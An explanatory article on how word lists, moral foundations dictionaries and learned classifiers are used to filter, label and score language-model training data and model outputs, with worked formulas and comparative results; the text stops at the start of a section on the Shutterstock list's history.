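# Word lists and moral lexicons for filtering and scoring AI training data

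## How a word list filters, labels or rewards text

A word list, or blocklist, is a fixed set of words or phrases that software looks for in a text. When the software finds one, it removes the text, flags it or passes it on for review. A lexicon is a word list that attaches information to each entry, such as a category or a weight. Dictionaries of moral vocabulary, for example, sort words into categories such as care and fairness, while weights let the software add up a score. Internet companies were already checking account names against lists of swear words in the mid-1990s. Developers of language models have since used word lists to delete training text, to label it, and to reward or penalise what a model writes.

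Most training text belongs to the pretraining corpus, the large body of writing from which a language model first learns, before its developers tune it to behave as an assistant. The model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words, so it picks up what the corpus contains. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which describes how Google made the corpus C4 from this archive, reports that the archive yields about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, most of it menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. Some of the rest is abusive or pornographic. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, gives the usual reason for removing such material, which is to make a model trained on the corpus less likely to write similar text. *A Survey on Data Selection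 for Language Models* (2024) found only limited research on how such filters affect the data and the models.

In the *Dolma* software, every filter combines a unit of text, a way of scoring it, and a policy for units that fail. With a word list, scoring starts by matching the text against the list.

### Matching

Software usually cleans up text before checking it against a word list. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) used 795 keywords to estimate how much cybersecurity text various datasets held. It removed web and email addresses, standardized spacing and special characters, and ignored capitalization. The first pass still missed every relevant text in other languages because all the keywords were English.

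The next step is to split the text into words. In English, spaces and punctuation mark most word boundaries. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Vietnamese puts spaces inside them. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) therefore used a statistical word-splitter for Chinese. For Vietnamese, it compared each space-separated unit, and every run of two or three neighbouring units, against the list. Matching phrases in any language also requires checking runs of words, such as pairs of adjacent words to find "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that web designers leave on unfinished pages. A phrase is less ambiguous than a single word, but the program will miss it if another word is inserted into it.

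A cruder method, substring matching, doesn't split the text into words and searches for the listed letters anywhere, even inside a longer word. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Filters have since made the same mistake, now called the Scunthorpe problem, with residents of Penistone and with the German word *Staatsexamen* (state examination), which contains "sex". Filters that replace the offending letters rather than block the text have turned "classic" into "clbuttic". The common patch is a second list of harmless words to ignore, which tends to grow as people complain.

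Whole-word matching avoids these errors by comparing only complete words, but it can miss words that the list was meant to catch. A list with only the singular of a noun will not match the plural, so the list maker must enter every inflected form or use a wildcard. The wildcard entry harm\* matches "harms" and "harmful", but also "harmony". Disguised spellings also get through, and Hotmail once advised a customer named Cockburn to use one by writing his surname with a zero.

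Whole-word matching also doesn't help when a word has two meanings. Spam filters have blocked résumés for containing the Latin honour "summa cum laude". In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that one common insult appeared often in the historical newspapers they examined, but always referred to female dogs or other animals.

A developer can mix the methods according to how ambiguous each word is. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the Technology Innovation Institute did this for the web addresses in its corpus. The institute matched unmistakably pornographic terms as substrings, since fraudulent sites may break up adult keywords to escape filters. It matched a second group only as whole words. "Softer" words, such as "webcam", counted only if an address contained at least two of them. It left short ambiguous strings out of the substring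 group so that addresses containing "massachusetts" would not match.

### From matches to a decision

Let *n* be the number of words in a document and *h* the number of matches. Four rules cover nearly everything in use.

- **Any match:** remove the document if *h* ≥ 1. C4's builders applied this rule with the Shutterstock list, about 400 English entries that a stock-photo company had compiled to clean up its search suggestions.
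- **Minimum count:** act if *h* ≥ *k*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set *k* at 2 for a list of 6,178 biological terms.
- **Matches per word:** remove the document if *h*/*n* is above a cutoff. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* native speakers chose the cutoff for each language, and the rule removed about 1% of documents.
- **Weighted sum:** compute *S* = (*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …)/*n*, where *h*₁ is the number of times the first entry occurs and *w*₁ is its weight, and act if *S* passes a threshold. A lexicon with categories produces one such sum for each category.

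The any-match rule, which removes a document if it contains even one listed word, removes more long documents than short ones, even when all of them are harmless. Suppose each word of harmless text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the list, perhaps because it is a surname or a medical term. A document of *n* words then has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of containing no match, so the rule removes a share of 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 5% of harmless 500-word documents and 39% of harmless 5,000-word documents.

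| Rule | 500 words | 5,000 words | 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one match | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| At least two matches | 0.1% | 9% | 96% |
| More than one match per 1,000 words | 4.9% | 0.001% | almost none |

*Share of harmless documents removed, if harmless text hits the list once in 10,000 words.*

Requiring a second match before removing a document keeps nearly all the short pages that a single match would have removed, but hardly any of the books. Dividing the number of matches by document length shifts the bias against short pages, because one chance match puts a 500-word page over the limit, while occasional matches in a long document average out.

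The arithmetic assumes that hits fall independently, but in real prose they cluster. An article about breast cancer, for example, repeats the listed word "breast" throughout. For the same overall rate of hits, clustering leaves more long documents untouched than the table suggests. The two-match rule also protects harmless documents less than it seems to, because a harmless document with one hit probably has several.

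### Removing a word, a line, a page or a website

C4's builders deleted every line that contained the word "Javascript", which usually appeared in notices about enabling it. When a page contained a word from the Shutterstock list, they deleted the whole page.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLUX* for cutting single lines rather than whole documents wherever possible. Their pipeline still rejects documents that come from adult websites, fail general quality tests, or lose more than 5% of their text to the cuts. They compared versions of their corpus by training small models of 530 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A standard set of document-level filters, including C4's word list, left 23.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their own version, which dropped the word list and used additional line-level rules, left 27.2 billion tokens, and the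 average benchmark score rose from 44.24 to 45.45. The two versions differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether dropping the list caused the gain.

The least a filter can remove is a single word. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) did this for a corpus of Project Gutenberg books, replacing each discriminatory word on a list from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the book. Books are so long that discarding every one that contained a listed word would have left very little to train on.

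Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing single tokens with removing whole documents, using a learned classifier rather than a word list. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. Removing tokens made models as bad at medical text as removing documents did, but harmed their performance on biology less. Token removal keeps the harmless text that is lost when a whole document is removed, but it leaves gaps in that text.

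A developer can also block whole websites. The list of banned domains in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* had 4.6 million entries. In a trial on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. The team inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than a hundred mistakes. These included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites with thousands of pages each, so they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed.

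This kind of blocking can also use word lists. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked a site when more than 0.5% of its pages contained flagged expressions. The team knew this would block many harmless sites, but preferred that to letting harmful ones through.

### Filtering, labelling and rewarding

When a list is used as a filter, a false match removes harmless text from the training data. Nobody notices unless someone examines the deleted pages, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) did for C4. The filter removes more text from some subjects and speakers than others, because the listed words are more common among them. A missed match leaves an unwanted document in the corpus, among hundreds of millions of others.

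A word list can match far too many documents and still be useful if a match only sends the document on for a closer look. In one of their set-ups, O'Brien and colleagues passed every document with two or more listed terms to a learned classifier, which made the decision. A false match then uses only a little computing time, but the classifier can't correct a miss because the document never reaches it.

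Labelling keeps the text and adds a tag to it. According to Arnett and colleagues, the developers of Google's PaLM 2 marked part of their training data with control tokens, which are tags recording how toxic a passage was. Toxicity here means roughly rude or hateful language likely to drive people from a discussion. A model trained this way learns what kind of text goes with each tag, so a developer can later ask it for non-toxic text. The scores for PaLM 2 came from a classifier, but a word list could also supply the tags. A wrong label teaches the model a wrong association, but developers can relabel the text for the next model.

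A word list can also be used to reward the model's own writing. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, software scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple score is *R* = *q* − *c* × *h*, where *q* is some measure of quality, *h* is the number of listed words in the answer and *c* is the penalty for each. Errors in the list are more troublesome here than in filtering because training changes the text in response to them. If the list lacks a euphemism, the euphemism scores higher than the listed word. If the list includes an anatomical term, training discourages the model from using that term even with a patient who needs it. The error rate can therefore grow as training goes on, whereas a filter's error rate on a fixed corpus stays the same.

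### Precision, recall and rare targets

Precision and recall measure how often a list is wrong. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real cases. Google's online machine learning course gives the formula as TP/(TP + FP), where TP counts the real cases flagged and FP counts the texts flagged by mistake. Recall is the share of real cases that the list flags, or TP/(TP + FN), where FN counts the real cases it missed. Adding words to a list can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision.

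Precision also depends on how common the target is. For example, a list might match 98% of dangerous pages and 5% of harmless ones. In a million pages, half of them dangerous, it would flag 490,000 dangerous pages and 25,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. If only one page in a thousand were dangerous, the same list and matching rule would flag 980 dangerous pages and 49,950 harmless ones, for a precision of just under 2%.

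A published precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test set. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of 98% for their biology list. Its precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, where more than two-fifths of the documents were real cases. Precision fell to 44% when they added ordinary web documents, but they chose these only from documents the list had already flagged, so every harmless one counted as an error. Their label counts give a better estimate of precision on the open web, 11%. The list flagged about 75,000 web documents, and the language model they used as a judge classified roughly 8,500 of them as real cases.

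### How a learned classifier differs

A learned classifier is trained on examples labelled by people or another model. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two labelled groups, and it can then score new text. fastText, the simplest type in common use, is fairly close to a weighted lexicon because it combines evidence from single words and short runs of words. But training sets its weights, and ordinary words count too, including those that make a text look harmless. Larger classifiers such as BERT take into account the words around each word, so the same word can affect the score differently in a clinic's leaflet and in an insult. A fixed list of single words can't make that distinction.

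A classifier's score also lets the developer choose how strictly to filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested five cutoffs, from 0.95 down to 0.3, on scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The word list it also describes, which flags text containing any listed word, has no such setting. In *Dolma*, where classifiers removed single sentences, a cutoff of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text and a cutoff of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The stricter cutoff generally produced better models, but the dataset's builders chose the looser one because they needed the text.

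To compare classifiers without choosing a cutoff, researchers often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged at every possible cutoff. Google describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen target text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on how rare target texts are, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still have very low precision on a web corpus where they are rare.

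Classifiers also make systematic errors, and these are harder to see than a word list's. Arnett and colleagues applied a classifier trained on modern web text to a sample of historical documents. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army".

### The case for lists

People who use word lists defend them first on the grounds that they need little computation. Looking up strings needs only ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines. The list that O'Brien and colleagues used cleared about 92% of pretraining documents, so the classifier in their two-stage version had to check about a twelfth of them. That version added only 0.83% to the computation required for training. A list's speed advantage matters much less when the alternative is fastText rather than BERT. Gowtham and colleagues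 needed 30 minutes to classify 100 billion tokens with fastText and 1,290 minutes with BERT.

Lists are also easy to inspect, since anyone can read 400 entries and object to one. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) invites additions and concedes that the choice of words is subjective. List makers for *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* were told to keep only words that people use systematically in a pornographic sense, and to drop anything with a medical, scientific or everyday use, along with all insults and all words for race or sexual orientation. A critic who disagrees with a choice can point to the exact word and have it changed. With a classifier, the critic can only collect examples of bad scores and ask for retraining.

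The same word list and matching code also give the same result on the same text every time. Arnett and colleagues object that results from closed commercial classifiers, by contrast, cannot be reproduced.

The last argument for word lists is that a person who knows the subject can write one in an afternoon without labelled data. Testing whether the list works still requires labelled data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a handwritten list to find text about AI turning against people, and testing it required labelling 529 documents. The goal was to match all 230 documents of this kind while removing less than 10% of the training data.

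## Moral foundations dictionaries and the classifiers that followed, 2009 to 2026

Psychologists first built moral foundations dictionaries for research, to measure how often, and in what terms, people talk about right and wrong. Other researchers have since labelled tens of thousands of posts and news sentences by hand for the same moral categories. When tested against these labels, the dictionaries mostly perform poorly. Classifiers trained on the labels do much better, at least on text similar to their training data.

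### The theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes appear in cultures that disagree about what is right. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's four claims: people are born with some moral foundations, culture then shapes them, moral judgments are often quick and intuitive, and there are several moral principles, which sometimes conflict. The theory would fail if any of these claims were false.

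Moral foundations theory originally had five foundations, each with a virtue side and a vice side, and each traced to a problem that human ancestors had to solve. Care (versus harm) comes from the need to protect children, although baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Fairness (versus cheating) comes from two-way partnerships, loyalty (versus betrayal) from holding a coalition together, authority (versus subversion) from living in hierarchies, and sanctity (versus degradation) from avoiding disease. Haidt later added liberty (versus oppression), which the main dictionaries leave out.

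Some psychologists reject this division in favor of dyadic morality, which reduces most moral judgments to perceived harm. Zangari and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which five factors fitted people's questionnaire answers better than two or three did, though still not very well. The dispute matters for word lists because five scores are more useful than one only if the five foundations can be distinguished in ordinary writing.

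### Three dictionaries

Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009 with a study of American politics. They found that liberals stressed care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five foundations more equal weight. Experts chose the words, and researchers usually ran the dictionary in LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* reports that the MFD has 156 whole words and 168 stems. The stems are wildcard entries, such as venerat\* under authority. An entry can belong to more than one foundation. For example, "exploit" counts towards both care and sanctity.

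Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released version 2.0 in 2019. They wrote down typical words for each foundation and used word2vec, a word embedding, to find similar ones. An embedding turns each word into a long list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The team chose by hand which of the nearest neighbours of its starting words to keep. The resulting dictionary had 2,104 words. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* gives an average of about 210 words per category, compared with about 32 in the original.

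In *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) relied on crowd workers instead of experts. They gave 1,010 news articles, most of them about politics, to 854 online workers. Each worker highlighted the parts of an article that expressed one assigned foundation. This produced 73,001 highlights, though the team later dropped those from workers who had spent less than 45 minutes on the task. When workers looking for a foundation came across a word, the share of times they highlighted it became the word's weight for that foundation. "Suffer" has a care weight of 0.32 because workers looking for care highlighted it 32% of the time. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words has five weights, one per foundation.

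| Foundation | Original MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, cruel, guard | mother, nurse, torture | tortured, pocket, income |
| Fairness | balance, bigot, honesty | liar, swindle, trust | rigged, throwing, tariffs |
| Loyalty | ally, enemy, united | homeland, infidelity, wife | wing, betrayal, couples |
| Authority | lawful, obey, protest | emperor, father, police | elect, throwing, rebellion |
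| Sanctity | chaste, germ, pious | catholic, leper, marry | swamp, rigged, tissue |

*Examples from each dictionary, with virtues and vices together. The eMFD words are among the fifteen with the highest weights for that foundation.*

The eMFD column shows the effect of having people highlight whole passages. "Pocket" has the second-highest care weight in the dictionary, presumably because it appeared in a few sentences about something cruel. "Swamp" scores high for sanctity, most likely because the articles date from 2012 to 2017, when politicians were promising to "drain the swamp". Crowd workers did find words that an expert would not have thought of, but some of those words are reliable only for news from those years.

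Other teams have kept adding dictionaries. MoralStrength (2020) expanded the original MFD with related words and added crowd workers' ratings of how strongly each word expressed its foundation. *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty* (Araque, Consoli and colleagues, 2024) covers the missing foundation, using tweets, political forums on Reddit, and matched articles from Wikipedia and its conservative rival Conservapedia. In one of its two methods, each word gets the moral label of the documents in which it appears most. *The extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* is based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. It outperformed earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in most of the ten comparisons its developers ran.

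### Scoring a sentence

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, describe how the three main dictionaries turn matches into scores. For the original MFD and version 2.0, the score for a foundation *f* is

*S*(*f*) = *h*(*f*)/*n*,

where *h*(*f*) is the number of words in the text that the dictionary lists under *f*, and *n* is the total number of words. The eMFD score is

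*S*(*f*) = (*w*₁(*f*) + *w*₂(*f*) + … + *w*ₘ(*f*))/*m*,

where *m* is the number of words that appear anywhere in the dictionary and *w*₁(*f*) is the first such word's weight for *f*.

The invented sentence "The cruel guard told the prisoners to obey" has eight words. The original dictionary lists "cruel" and "guard" under care and "obey" under authority. Suppose the weighted dictionary also contains "prisoners" and has the made-up weights below.

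| Word | Care, by count | Authority, by count | Care, weighted | Authority, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruel | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| guard | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| prisoners | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| obey | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Score** | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.90/4 = 0.225 | 1.00/4 = 0.25 |

Counting the words makes the sentence mainly about care, while weighting them puts authority slightly ahead. A high care score means that a text concerns care or harm, whether or not anyone in it is kind, so "cruel" should count towards it. "Guard" should not, because it is in the dictionary for its sense of protecting people, and the program can't detect that this guard is the one doing the harm. Both methods also ignore negation, so "The guard was never cruel" would get the same credit for "cruel".

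The count-based formula also divides by all the words in the text, while the weighted formula divides only by the words that match the dictionary. Adding eight neutral words to the sentence, such as "late on Tuesday afternoon in the kitchen garden", halves both count-based scores but leaves the weighted scores unchanged, as long as none of the new words is in the dictionary. An eMFD score therefore describes the moral associations of the matched words but doesn't measure how much of the text they make up.

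### What was wrong with the dictionaries

Nguyen and colleagues compared the three dictionaries and found little overlap. When the original's stems are written out as 591 full words, it shares 281 words with version 2.0, which is under half of the original and about a seventh of version 2.0. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5% appear in neither of the others. "Authority" scores from two studies using different dictionaries may therefore be based on almost entirely different words.

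The lists also cover inflected forms inconsistently. Version 2.0 has every form of "desecrate", but it has "deify" without "deified". Reducing each word in the text to its base form before looking it up fixes some of these gaps, but it doesn't help with "bully", which can be a noun, a verb or an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent".

The team scored 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Longer posts had more matches. The correlation between length and matches, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.59 for the original MFD, 0.72 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD, which makes counting eMFD matches almost the same as counting words. Dividing by length removed the pattern, but a single word can still decide the result. In a post of about 140 words about a sister addicted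 to methamphetamine, version 2.0 detected authority only because the sister "refuses" help.

Version 2.0 also lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. Posts that mention a father scored much higher on authority than posts that mention a mother, and the reverse was true for care. Some of this gap is automatic, since posts are in the father group because they contain a word that also adds a point for authority. A researcher using the scores could easily misreport the gap as a finding about how people see their parents. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the posts with their own classifier, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

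### Mformer

That classifier, Mformer, is a set of five models, one per foundation. Each is a copy of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. The 87,135 examples were tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments from three existing collections, and the news sentences came from the same articles and highlights that produced the eMFD. The team counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, reasoning that annotators miss a foundation more often than they see one that isn't there. They trained on 90% of the examples and tested on the rest. A single model that predicted all five foundations at once did considerably worse.

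| Foundation | Original MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

*AUC on the held-out examples. Guessing gives 0.5.*

Ignoring context explains only part of word counting's poor performance. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a much simpler classifier that ignores context too, in effect a lexicon of 12,586 words with weights learned from the labelled examples. Its AUC was 0.78 for care, 0.76 for loyalty, 0.75 for authority and 0.71 for sanctity. For loyalty, the best dictionary had an AUC of 0.60, and a model that reads words in context reached 0.83. On those four foundations, the labelled data accounts for about half or more of the improvement from the best dictionary to the contextual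 model. A developer with a poor lexicon and some labelled text could get a good part of that improvement by refitting the weights.

The comparison favours trained models because the test examples came from the same three collections as the training examples. On four outside datasets, Mformer still usually did best, beating a stronger baseline, a simple classifier built on sentence embeddings, by up to 17%, but its scores varied widely. On 115 short descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists had written to illustrate one foundation each, its AUC was 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, slightly below the simpler classifier. It tended to classify one loyalty example, about a head cheerleader booing her own school's team, as authority. On two large sets of moral rules of thumb, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Nguyen and colleagues blame noisy labels for these results, citing "It's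 wrong to fight in an unjust war", which the annotators had not marked as being about fairness.

The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had used version 2.0 to find which foundations dominate different kinds of conflict on r/AmItheAsshole. For posts about family and marriage, the dictionary had identified every foundation except fairness as dominant, while Mformer identified only loyalty. The two tools differed similarly on most of the 47 topics, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that other published findings from moral dictionaries should be re-examined.

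### MoralBERT

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, built a similar set of classifiers with stricter labels and finer categories. They trained a separate BERT model for each virtue and each vice, including liberty and oppression, on about 36,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. They counted a label only if at least half the annotators agreed on it. In one version, a second part of the network predicted which platform a post came from. They trained the main model to avoid features that helped with this prediction, to keep it from learning patterns specific to one site.

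The team reported F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are. On held-out posts from the same three platforms, the version with platform guessing averaged 0.48 across all categories except liberty and oppression. GPT-4, which the team simply prompted to assign the categories, averaged 0.31, and the MoralStrength lexicon averaged 0.26. The lexicon scored higher than GPT-4 on fairness, authority, subversion and degradation, and on degradation its 0.28 was also slightly above MoralBERT's 0.25.

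MoralBERT lost its lead over GPT-4 when Preniqi and colleagues trained it on Twitter and Reddit posts and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination. GPT-4 averaged 0.25 and the better MoralBERT version 0.24. On liberty, which vaccine arguments often invoke, GPT-4 scored 0.39 and MoralBERT 0.19, though only tweets were available to train MoralBERT for that test. Human annotators also found the Facebook posts difficult, and their agreement was only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

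### Asking a language model instead

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could label moral content from instructions alone, which would make fine-tuned classifiers unnecessary. Using about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments, they compared the answers of five models from Anthropic and OpenAI with those of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, which they had fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

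With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 71% of the tweets that annotators had marked for loyalty, and GPT-4o-mini missed 88%. When a more detailed prompt told the models to look for every foundation, Sonnet 3.7 missed 44%, but it wrongly marked 27% of the other tweets for loyalty, up from 7%. Skórski and Landowska conclude that prompting can't replace fine-tuning and that the models have fundamental limitations in moral reasoning.

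Their own results support a narrower conclusion, because a version of the classifier trained only on Reddit did little better on tweets than Sonnet 3.7 with the detailed prompt.

| Foundation | Classifier trained on tweets | Classifier trained on Reddit | Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | Sonnet 3.7, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
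| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

*F1 on tweets, from Skórski and Landowska.*

Most of the classifier's advantage over a well-prompted model therefore came from training on tweets labelled by the same group of people. It presumably learned something about morality and something about how those annotators used the labels. The labelling rule also affects the scores. Skórski and Landowska, like Nguyen and colleagues, counted a foundation as present if any one annotator had marked it, so a model that always agreed with the majority would still be scored as missing every case that only one annotator had marked.

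*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (2024) offers some support for fine-tuning. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì trained RoBERTa on one part of a Reddit collection, such as comments on French politics, and found that it worked well on the other parts. Because all the parts came from the same platform and annotation project, the experiment tested only whether the model could handle a change of topic.

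In a different task, language models over-reported moral content. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, asked people and models to find moralizations in German text, which are passages that use a moral value to support a demand. On a sample of 150 passages, experts on the project found moralizations in 38% on average, student assistants in 23–24% and language models in 59%. A common mistake, and the one a word list makes, was to label a passage because it contained a word such as "duty" or "responsibility", even in a neutral report or a quotation. Whether models find too little or too much moral content therefore depends on the definition and on whose labels count as correct. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are now well behind the best available, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

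### What the dictionaries have done for AI research

Researchers mostly use moral dictionaries on text that models have written. Simmons's 2022 paper on "moral mimicry" used them to score the justifications that language models gave for moral judgments after a prompt assigned them a political identity. The moral reasons in those justifications fit the assigned identity. Dictionaries are better for comparing sets of texts like these than for labelling single texts, because many errors affect both sets equally and cancel out. But if the word list contains a stereotype about fathers, and one identity leads the model to write more about them, the resulting error doesn't cancel.

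Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, extended the method to other languages by translating the eMFD from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and checked the translations by translating them back. They had models reason through moral dilemmas in each language, treated each sentence of the reasoning as one step, and averaged the dictionary's weights within each step. In a revised version of the study, they applied this to Qwen-3.5-27B, the best performer of the 13 models they tested. Moral language stayed fairly strong throughout the reasoning in English and Chinese, was weaker throughout in Hindi, and declined towards the end in Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

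These differences are hard to interpret because a lower score could come from the model's reasoning or from the dictionary. The weights are based on what readers of English-language political news highlighted, and a translated word keeps its English weight whether or not Hindi speakers use it in the same moral contexts. Russian and Arabic words also have many more forms than English ones, and missing forms were already a problem in English.

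Farid and colleagues also used the dictionary to score the dilemmas and test whether their wording predicted the models' verdicts. In four of the six languages, the models more often judged an action permissible when the dilemma had more care-related wording. A dictionary cannot identify a utilitarian argument. To find out which ethical theories the models were relying on, the researchers asked another language model to judge, and compared its answers with an expert's on 40 samples of reasoning.

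The other main use is finding passages for people to label. Moralizing passages are too scarce for annotators to find enough by reading at random, so Becker and colleagues built a dictionary to search for them. They started with 130 German words, such as those for "freedom" and "guilt", added words that tend to occur alongside them, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. This left 3,000 entries, including some that are moral only in context, such as "guise". The team then searched parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports and four other kinds of text for five-sentence passages containing at least one entry.

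Moralizations made up only 18% of the passages in the training and development portions of the resulting collection, and 45% in the test portion, where three experts reviewed passages first judged neutral and reclassified many of them. Even 45% would be poor precision for a filter, but here the matches only went to annotators, and the neutral passages serve as negative examples for training a classifier. Nobody knows how many moralizations the dictionary missed.

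A stricter matching rule would have given the annotators less to read. Among the passages on which people and models largely agreed, 90% of the moralizations contained at least five moral words, compared with 25% of the neutral passages. But a stricter rule would also have excluded the subtler moralizations, which are the most important examples for training classifiers.

Moral dictionaries are also used on a large scale outside AI research. The GDELT Project monitors news around the world and supplied the articles for the eMFD. Its *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!* describes how the project added the dictionary to the measures it calculates for each article. These measures include the number of matched words, which users can divide by the article's length.

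All these projects use a dictionary to measure or find text, and none uses one to remove text from a pretraining corpus. The dictionaries would make bad blocklists because they deliberately include virtues as well as vices, with entries such as "mother", "peace", "benefit" and "trust". Deleting every page with a match would remove pages about compassion as well as pages about cruelty. A later section covers the problems with using moral scores as a reward for a model's writing.

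### Reading morality from inside a model

Since a language model already represents the meaning of what it reads, it might be possible to measure moral content there instead of counting words. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, first posted in January 2026, tried this on 14 open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team gathered about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a control set about breaches of mere convention, and recorded the activations at the last token of each scenario. The direction for care, for example, is

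*v* = (average activation for care scenarios) − (average activation for comparison scenarios),

scaled to a length of 1. To score a new text, they multiplied its activations by *v*, number by number, and added up the results. A higher total means that the text lies further in the care direction. The sum looks much like a weighted lexicon's, but the activations depend on the whole passage.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled. In the seven models that had only been pretrained, each of the five directions separated comments about its foundation from the baseline to a statistically significant degree. They take this as evidence that models learn several distinct moral concepts just from predicting text. However, the weakest combinations of model and foundation had an AUC only a little above 0.55, no better than dictionaries typically score, although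 the two tests used different comparisons. These results also came from whichever layer worked best. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral comments scored below the baseline, when they should have scored above it, in 33% of layers on average. Training that model to follow instructions cut the figure to 4%, but similar training made all five foundations harder to tell apart in Qwen2.5-7B. A score from one model therefore can't be used in place of a score from another.

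The evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. When the team added the direction for a moral foundation to a model's activations as it answered a standard moral questionnaire, the model's answers shifted towards that foundation, and subtracting the direction shifted them away. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the size of the shift closely tracked how much of the direction was added or subtracted. A word list can't be used to change a model's answers in this way because it has no connection to the model's internal workings.

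Moral directions are still a long way from replacing dictionaries or classifiers for scoring text. They require access to a model's activations, a set of labelled scenarios, and enough computing power to run every document through a language model. Yu and colleagues did not compare them with Mformer or any dictionary on the same texts. When they broke the directions down into smaller features, such as physical suffering and emotional distress, they used the MFD 2.0 dictionary to help link those features to moral meanings.

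## From search suggestions to web-scale training data, 2012 to 2020

In 2012, engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock published the list that kept bad words out of its website's search suggestions. By 2019, Google was using the list to decide which web pages to train its T5 language model on.

### A list for a search box

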